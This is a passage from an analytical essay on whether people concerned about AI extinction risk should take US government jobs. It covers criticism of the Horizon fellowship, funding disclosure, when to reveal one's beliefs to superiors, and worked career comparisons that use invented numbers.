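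Some people who fear extinction complain that Horizon isn't selective enough. *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, a forum post, describes its fellows as a mix of people who worry about existential risk and people who want technology policy to go well in general. It also suggests that some fellows are working in the opposite direction. Others replied that their experience had been different. The evidence is thin, but it fits Horizon's account better than the idea of a disciplined network.

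The charge that fellows crowded out attention to present harms is hard to test. Politico showed they were close to the people writing bills and at least two attended a closed Senate meeting on AI, but it didn't identify a provision that a fellow had added or a protection that one had removed. President Biden's executive order later that month covered discrimination, privacy and workers as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. That is some evidence against the charge, though Biden's staff wrote the order and Raji was mainly worried about Congress.

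Open Philanthropy's answer about money also leaves part of the complaint unaddressed. A donor who wants nothing for himself can still want a particular law, and may push for it harder than a company would. The critics had good reason to ask for disclosure even if Moskovitz never made any money from AI.

### Criticism from the right

Conservatives later made similar complaints about different policies. In 2025 the Washington Examiner reported that a Horizon fellow had worked for Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for the most advanced chips. Banks's office didn't answer when asked whether the fellow had helped write the bill. Another fellow had gone to the export-control bureau in Leah's department to research whether the controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. The government later offered him a job.

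The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon said that hosts decide what fellows work on and that its fellows and donors hold a wide range of political views. A source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and export controls.

By September 2026 senior officials were attacking effective altruism. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries called the ideology dangerous. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes a memo in which the White House accused effective altruists of choosing "shrimp over families", a reference to their interest in animal welfare. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described organisations linked to the movement as a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing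 for regulation. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that people sometimes misunderstand the movement's unusual ideas and that it should explain them better.

In 2023 the critics feared that the network would help leading AI companies, whereas the administration fears that it will hold AI back. A licensing law could do both, by keeping out new competitors and slowing development. The two groups disagree about which result would be bad, but both object to people with a shared aim gaining influence that voters can't see.

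Horizon's finances make that objection harder to dismiss. Good Ventures, another organisation run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon's largest listed grants for 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, came from the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million). Both manage donor-advised funds, which let people recommend grants from money they have already given away, so tax filings name the fund's manager, not the original donor. fundsforNGOs, a directory for charities, reports that Horizon takes no corporate or government money. Horizon also has a rule against accepting donors who want to influence specific policies, but an outsider can't check how well that rule works without knowing who the donors are.

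### How do other fellowships compare?

Privately funded staff were common in Washington before Horizon. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) describes TechCongress, which Travis Moore founded after he struggled to find technical advice as a congressional staffer. He modelled it on a programme run by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health charity, that brings medical professionals to Congress for a year. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* explains that the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, trains people already working in government.

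| Programme | Whom it takes | Where they work | What the organisers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Specialists, mostly in AI and biotechnology | Congress, federal agencies and think tanks | Over 100 placed by late 2025; over 90% of former fellows in full-time policy or government jobs |
| TechCongress | Technology experts | Congress | 140 placed by February 2026; two-thirds move into public service or nonprofits |
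| Conservative AI Policy Fellowship | Mid-career staff | The congressional or administration posts they already hold | Training, with no new placements |

Horizon counts jobs in policy, while TechCongress counts jobs in public service and nonprofits, so the percentages in the table don't show that Horizon keeps more people in government.

Stretton's rule would bar fellows from any subject on which their funder has specific policy interests. Applied consistently, it could also keep health fellows away from health legislation if their foundation had a view on it. Congress could adopt such a rule, but it would lose experts in the subjects where it needs them. It would lose much less by requiring every fellowship to name its donors and every office to name its fellows, and readers of a bill could then judge for themselves.

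When critics singled Horizon out in 2023, Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science as similar programmes. The comparison is fair, but the organisations are not entirely separate. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, a profile in a database of grants, lists $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress and $150,000 to the Association. The Foundation for American Innovation also co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers that Horizon helped to launch. A congressional office that wanted a technologist with no link to Horizon's donors might have to check candidates' funding ties carefully.

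Congress could reduce the problem by hiring its own experts. It had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until the 1990s, which cost $22 million a year by the end. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Transformer that private fellowships do more good than harm, but he asked why Congress relies on them when it could pay for the staff itself. Zwetsloot has also said he hopes such programmes will one day be unnecessary. Without fellows or their own experts, lawmakers would depend more on companies. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, though only part of that concerned AI.

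### Should she tell people what she fears?

Skaggs's demand for disclosure applies to Leah too, even if no foundation pays her. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) argues that people who fear extinction should say so plainly. Alfour devised a campaign for ControlAI, which lobbies politicians about superintelligence. He thinks most policymakers have never heard the case that AI could cause extinction, yet many policy organisations act as if policymakers had heard it and remained unconvinced, so these organisations avoid the subject to seem respectable. If Alfour is right, officials who wait for the topic to sound normal before raising it help delay its acceptance.

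Trying to keep something private can also do more damage than disclosing it would. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to several people and asked them to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND explained that the proposal wasn't final, which is an ordinary reason for such a request. But once Politico had the email, the request looked like evidence of a hidden campaign.

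The case for tact is that officials don't normally announce why they took a job. Leah's neighbour hasn't told the director that he wants a promotion, and nobody thinks he's dishonest. A memo on memory bandwidth doesn't need to discuss human extinction. Leah can put her arguments in terms that matter to the reader without saying anything false, and doing so is a normal professional skill. Alfour's advice also suits campaigners, whose job is to raise the alarm, better than analysts, who have to answer the question they were asked.

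Tact has limits, though. Suppose Leah supports a rule on rented chips and gives only the argument about Chinese weapons. If she believes that argument, her director loses little by not hearing the other one, since both lead to the same rule. Now suppose the office is considering tests for American models. The director wants American companies to move quickly, while Leah would be glad if the tests slowed them down. If she presents the tests as a way to win foreign customers and doesn't mention the delay, he may accept advice he would have examined more closely if he had known her aim. She should tell him that she thinks the delay is worth having, and why.

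Direct questions are simpler. If her director asks whether she belongs to the effective altruism movement or believes that AI could kill everyone, Leah can decline to discuss her private beliefs where the rules allow it, but she can't give a false answer. Telling the truth may hurt her under an administration that attacks the movement by name, and Collin Burns's few days at the testing centre show how quickly a political connection can end an appointment. But a lie would give her superiors a good reason to distrust her technical work as well.

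Even when staying silent is honest, an official who never mentions her concern may gradually stop acting on it. Leah could raise hers early in a way that fits the job, by telling her director that she worries about losing control of advanced systems and would like to work on cases where that matters. He might give those cases to someone else, but he could at least take her concern into account when reading her memos, and the analyst who worries about China could tell the director where he disagrees with her.

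## When is a government job better than the alternatives?

Leah could talk about extinction much more freely in most jobs outside government. With her degree, she might study AI policy at a think tank, campaign for a law, join an AI company or do technical safety research at a university. She could also take an ordinary well-paid job and donate part of her salary.

| Option | Access to decisions | Freedom to speak | Time before it can matter | Undoing a mistake |
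|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Direct, but limited by rank | Little in public, more in memos | Months for a specialist, many years for a career official | Hard once companies or other laws rely on the policy |
| Think tank | Through officials who choose to listen | Wide, if funders and managers allow it | Unpredictable | A later report can correct it |
| Advocacy | Through pressure on lawmakers | Wide | Short when the subject is in the news | Opponents may remember it for years |
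| AI company | Direct, over one company's models | Whatever the employer allows | Weeks or months | Easy to change a practice, impossible to recall model files anyone can download |
| Technical research | None until somebody uses the result | Wide | Often years | Other researchers can correct it |
| Donating | None, since the recipients decide | Complete | As soon as a recipient can hire | She can stop giving |

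At a think tank, Leah could publish a report on rented chips under her own name and describe loss of control as plainly as she liked, but the Commerce Department could ignore the report. *The US AI policy landscape* calls the influence of think tanks and advocacy groups "lumpy", so a report might have no effect for years and then shape a rule within weeks. Inside the department, she could help write that rule, but she couldn't publish her doubts about it.

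### What 80,000 Hours now advises

In its current review of government careers, 80,000 Hours argues that good ideas are often easier to find than people who can implement them. Implementation requires getting the details right, dealing with other agencies and drafting language that withstands scrutiny.

The review uses the opioid epidemic as a cautionary example. American voters wanted federal action, and Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022. The laws mainly dealt with prescription drugs, while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase. This shows that a popular law can miss a threat that changes. But even perfectly administered prescription rules would not have stopped fentanyl, so the example is more relevant to choosing the right target than to implementation.

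80,000 Hours also warns that officials are more likely to do harm by accident than people in most other AI governance careers. They might tie AI safety to one political camp, which makes it easier for the other to dismiss. They might also hold back extremely useful technology or give the impression that someone has the danger under control. Suppose Leah's office makes companies report any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The secretary could then tell Congress that the government is watching the dangerous models, even if a smaller model that nobody has to report is more dangerous.

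According to 80,000 Hours, a harmful policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report or a company's practice. Recent AI policy has been easier to reverse than this suggests, as with Biden's executive order and broad chip controls. But the order's computing threshold remains in California law, so a mistake in a definition can outlast the policy that introduced it.

Leah's colleagues may add to this risk because most of them, as the review warns, won't be prioritising AI safety and so may be less able to catch her mistakes about it. Specialists at a think tank would soon tell her that her threshold misses small but dangerous models, whereas her director might simply accept it. 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding actions that could do great damage, learning from experienced people in the field, and choosing projects that match one's abilities. Leah can learn from experienced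 people more easily than she can choose her projects, since other people will assign them.

The review generally advises against a low-level civil-service job as a first step, because it usually takes a long time to reach a senior one. But it also says people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference, since decision makers often defer to experts such as agency employees and congressional staff. Both can be true if the junior person knows something her superiors need. 80,000 Hours makes an exception to its advice against starting in the civil service for people who already have a lot of relevant experience outside government or are fairly senior civil servants.

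Leah has a relevant degree but little experience, so the exception barely covers her. But the review names the export-control bureau as central to AI policy, and her office is short of people who understand how companies train models. The warning applies much more strongly to a generalist whose first post would have nothing to do with AI.

### Should many more people enter government?

*Why More EAs Should Work in Government*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, makes a broader case. It suggests that of every 100 effective altruists choosing a career today, at least 20 and probably more should enter government. Governments control far more money than charities do. Private donors spend around $220 million a year on protecting farmed animals, while the US agriculture department has a budget in the billions. The post concedes that entry-level jobs may bring no immediate influence, but recommends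 working up slowly and then helping others to follow.

One reader replied that about 10% of people in the movement's last survey already planned to work in government or policy, and another 14% had not decided. The 10% includes people heading for think tanks and counts plans rather than jobs, so the share who will become officials is probably smaller. The same reader asked which fields should lose people to supply the extra officials. The post doesn't address this question, even though every safety researcher who becomes an official leaves some research undone. Without a comparison of that loss with the benefit of another official, 20 in 100 is little more than a hunch that the present number is too low.

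Another commenter made the better argument that a charity rewards its staff for doing good, so whoever replaces one of them will probably try to do good too. A government department may reward an official for processing files quickly, and the replacement will do that. The best opportunities in government are then the ones to do good that nobody measures. Leah reasons similarly about the runner-up. But the commenter's example is an official who "quietly" changes purchasing standards to help animals, which is hard to reconcile with letting superiors decide.

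The Forum post and the 80,000 Hours review conflict less than they seem to, because the movement could have too few officials even if an entry-level civil service job is a poor place to start.

### Doing good at work or giving money away

Economists have modelled the choice between public service and donating. In the model of Dur and van Lent (2017), in *Serving the Public Interest in Several Ways*, a worker picks a regular job or a public service job, then decides how hard to work and how much to give to charity. Her satisfaction is

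pay − d − ½θe² + γ ln(d + βe)

plus or minus a fixed amount for anything else she likes or dislikes about the public job, such as the commute. Here d is her donation, e is her effort, and θ measures how costly she finds effort. γ is her altruism. β is how much good a unit of effort does, and it is zero in the regular job.

In the regular job she can do good only by giving, and she gives exactly γ. In the public job she starts with effort, because a little effort is an easy way to help. Each further unit of effort is harder than the last, and eventually donating becomes easier. She donates nothing until γ passes β²/θ. Beyond that threshold she works no harder but gives γ − β²/θ.

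As an illustration with invented numbers, let β = 2 and θ = 1, which puts the threshold at 4.

| Altruism (γ) | Regular job: donation | Public job: good done at work | Public job: donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 4 | 5 |

A mildly altruistic worker does twice as much good in the public job as in the alternative. A very altruistic worker does 9 units of good in either job, so becoming even more altruistic would not make the public job more attractive to her. She chooses between them based on pay and how much she would like the work.

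Dur and van Lent analyzed survey answers from 7,527 German workers. Public-sector workers gave about €33 a year less to charity than equally altruistic private-sector workers, a gap close to 30% of the average donation. The gap nearly vanished once they accounted for income, so many public-sector workers may give less because they earn less than similar people elsewhere. Dutch data that followed the same people over several years gave some evidence that workers, mainly older ones, volunteer less while they hold public jobs.

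Two assumptions limit what Leah can take from the model. It assumes that workers enjoy having contributed whether or not someone else would have done the same, so it leaves out what the runner-up would have done in the job. It also treats a donation and an hour of public work as perfect substitutes. Leah's money could pay a researcher to study rented chips, but it could not give that researcher an official's role in drafting the rule.

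### If the decisive policies come soon

A career official might need ten years to reach a post with real influence over AI policy. That is too late if governments make the most important decisions before 2030.

*How Anthropic Courted Trump* reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI model being able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano has estimated a 15% risk of catastrophic loss of control within three years. Both could be right, because a model could build its successor without anyone losing control. Neither forecast gives a date for the decisive policies. Some rules would be useful only if they were in place before such a model was built, while others might follow an accident years later.

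Leah can still see how much the date matters. In the next table, the first three columns of numbers give invented chances, in percent, that she changes a decisive policy if it comes in that period. The last two give her overall chance under two beliefs about when the policy will come. Under "soon", it has a 60% chance of coming in the next three years, and under "late", a 20% chance. Both split the remaining probability equally between the other two periods.

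| Plan | Within 3 years | In 4–10 years | After 10 years | Overall, if soon | Overall, if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year climb | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Two-year specialist post now | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Outside job, ready to be called in | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

With these numbers, the specialist post beats climbing the ranks only if the chance that the decisive policies come within three years is above about 55%. Someone who thinks early decisions are only fairly likely might still do better to climb, because seniority is worth so much if the decisions come late. The outside job is narrowly the best plan when the chance of early decisions is between 50% and about 57%, and it comes second under both beliefs in the table.

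*The US AI policy landscape* suggests that people who expect the key decisions within three to five years should focus on AI earlier in their careers, for example as congressional staff. It also recommends preparing for "policy windows", the short periods when a crisis or discovery makes action possible. Covid-19, for instance, quickly turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers.

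One such window opened in 2026. The Trump administration had wanted to leave AI companies alone, but Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported in May that this position was breaking down as models grew more powerful. By then, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* points out, companies were again letting the government review their models before wide release, much as they had under Biden.

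Few people got the chance to shape American AI policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, claimed on a podcast that roughly 15 people were improvising the country's AI governance, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026). Ball was criticising the government's approach and was about to join OpenAI, so this is a critic's estimate. But if it is even roughly right, a new analyst at the Commerce Department would have had no part in most of this work, while one more technical expert in a top role might have mattered a good deal. In June, Axios reported that the national cyber director's head of policy, Thomas Lind, planned to leave, further reducing the administration's technical expertise.

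Specialists can sometimes get a job near the top of government without working their way up through it. Jason Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring Ben Buchanan into the Biden White House from the think tank Matheny had founded, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The newspaper also quotes critics who see a conflict of interest, because a major investor in Anthropic had funded the think tank. Buchanan spent his years of preparation outside government, where he could publish.

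Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) proposes preparing "emergency teams" of AI experts whom the government could borrow in a crisis. This would suit people who are unsure when they would be needed, since they could do useful work elsewhere until an agency called. But security clearances can take many months, and employers would have to agree to release people at short notice. Officials would also have to want their help, and may not call on experts from effective altruist organisations if the White House distrusts effective altruists.

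Leah should also allow for more than one decisive moment. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that, in August 2026, the White House would not publish its framework for evaluating advanced models. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would instead create a civilian-led system for overseeing such models. If Congress passed it, somebody would have to hire the staff and write the rules, which could take years.

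### Why do officials move to AI companies?

Several people with government experience joined leading AI companies in 2026, which could suggest that companies now matter more than governments. Dean Ball became head of Strategic Futures, a small team at OpenAI whose work includes catastrophic risk and the company's relations with governments. He told Axios that a leading AI developer was a new kind of institution and that he had a chance to shape it (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Exame's *OpenAI contrata lenda do Google e ex-assessor de IA de Trump* (2026) quotes him arguing that AI companies will have to lead on governance almost by necessity, so their internal rules will matter more than most people realise.

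If Ball is right, Leah should consider working on those rules. But he had left the White House the year before and returned to a think tank, so he did not give up a government post for OpenAI. James Baker had even less choice. He ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term threats, until the administration closed it in 2025. Washington Technology's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he will now lead Anthropic's analysis of how AI affects American institutions and competition with China.

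Anthropic has also hired several officials from the Biden administration, including Joel Meyer from the Department of Homeland Security and three former members of the National Security Council staff. Senior officials in such jobs usually leave when the presidency changes party, so their moves are at least as much evidence of where they could find work on AI after an election as of where they thought they would have the most influence.

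The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, sees a commercial motive for such hiring. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) describes it as a way for the industry to get loose regulation and lucrative contracts. Meyer's new job, for example, is to run Anthropic's work with federal civilian agencies. The company also spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. A former official could sincerely want to reduce the risk of extinction and still be useful to Anthropic mainly for her government contacts.

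Companies pay for that knowledge because governments can hurt them. The administration lifted its export controls on Anthropic's best models after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. Earlier in the year, the White House had influenced how Anthropic released Mythos, even though it had no specific legal authority to block the release. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* attributes this to the company's fear of worsening a bad relationship. In 2026, senior people on both sides of such negotiations had the influence, and junior staff on either side had little.

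Company staff may have more freedom to speak than officials do, though it varies. Posts on the blog of Ball's team give their authors' own views, according to *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), but OpenAI owns the blog and could change that policy. When OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work, Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware in its robotics division, resigned and publicly explained her objections (Mint's *Anthropic’s standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* quotes her post). An official can also resign and object publicly, but she can't reveal classified information.

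### A generalist with two offers

Ruth, a hypothetical 24-year-old, has a history degree and a year of campaign experience. The US Department of Energy has offered her a permanent junior post that rarely involves AI. A California state senator who sits on a committee dealing with AI bills wants to hire her as an aide.

80,000 Hours' advice favours working for a state senator, because states move faster than the federal government, fewer people compete for the jobs, and state laws can shape the national debate. Its review singles out California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington. But Congress may override state laws on AI.

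Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth would change 0.10 AI decisions a year in the state job, but only 0.01 if Congress overrode the state's laws. In the federal job she would average 0.03 a year over ten years, nearly all of it after promotion. The state job is better if the chance of an override is below 78%. If a federal decision matters twice as much because it covers the whole country, that threshold drops to 44%. If it matters four times as much, the federal job is better even if there is no chance of an override.

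So Ruth needs to find out how likely an override is, whether the senator works on AI bills or merely sits on the committee, and when the senator's term ends. The state job would also tie her to the senator's party. She could also change her mind if she had an early chance to move within the Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories that house major supercomputers. If she expects the decisive policies to come after 2036 and would enjoy a long federal career, the slow route looks much better.

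### An engineer with two offers

Anil, another hypothetical applicant, has spent fifteen years building machine-learning systems. He can take a two-year post at the US testing centre for $190,000 a year, or join the safety team of an AI company for $900,000 a year. If he joined the company, he would donate $400,000 a year, enough to pay for two researchers at a nonprofit.

Suppose his work at the centre does 100 units of good a year if someone acts on his findings and 20 if nobody does. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average is 60. At the company, his own work adds 30, since the runner-up would do most of it anyway, and each of the two researchers he pays for adds 10, for a total of 50. These figures are invented to show which facts would change the answer.

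| What Anil learns | Testing centre | AI company | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 60 | 50 | Centre |
| There is only a 25% chance that anyone will act on his findings | 40 | 50 | Company |
| The centre's runner-up would do 80% of the same work | 12 | 50 | Company |
| The company has no good runner-up, so his work there is worth 60 | 60 | 80 | Company |
| He wouldn't really donate | 60 | 30 | Centre |
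| The "safety" job mostly speeds up product releases, which does 30 units of harm | 60 | −10 | Centre |

Anil can check several of these before he decides. He could ask the centre who has acted on its findings since the White House stopped it from publishing, and how long the post has been vacant. He could ask the company's current safety staff when they last delayed a release. Whether he would follow through on his intention to donate is harder to check, but he can look at how much he gave last year.

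Very high pay would change the result. Mint reports that the most sought-after AI researchers can get pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If Anil could give away $20 million a year, he could fund 100 researchers instead of two, and his donations would outweigh everything else in the table. This assumes that 100 good researchers are available and a nonprofit could manage them.

The order of the jobs matters too. An engineer who leaves the testing centre after two years can probably still get a job at a company. Someone who goes to a company first may acquire shares he has to sell and connections that an administration dislikes, as Collin Burns did. Anil could therefore try government first and lose less if it turned out to be a mistake. This argument is weaker if he thinks the company will train its most dangerous model within those two years.

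### An official deciding whether to stay

In early 2025 a federal employee who had worked on AI policy for almost four years asked 80,000 Hours whether to stay. The employee had no leadership role and had doubted the job's effect even before the new administration began to cut the government. The adviser replied in *Ask a career advisor* that staying could be worth it, because the government had few people who understood AI and might soon have fewer. She was less keen on the employee's idea of moving to the agriculture department, because it would waste much of their AI policy experience and might be no more stable.

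An office's only AI expert may still have little influence if nobody asks for her opinion. But the adviser's argument is stronger when departments are shrinking, because someone who leaves may not be replaced. Leaving is also hard to reverse, because an official who resigns in two weeks might need months of applications and a new clearance to return.

An employee deciding whether to stay can consider what would change if they left. If nobody else would notice that a draft rule had stopped mentioning dangerous models, the employee has a reason to stay even in a bad year. That reason no longer applies if superiors have ignored every such comment for four years. The adviser also warned about burnout and advised against staying in a job that made the employee miserable. She said several nonprofits and think tanks were hiring, though other people leaving the government would be competing for the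 same jobs.
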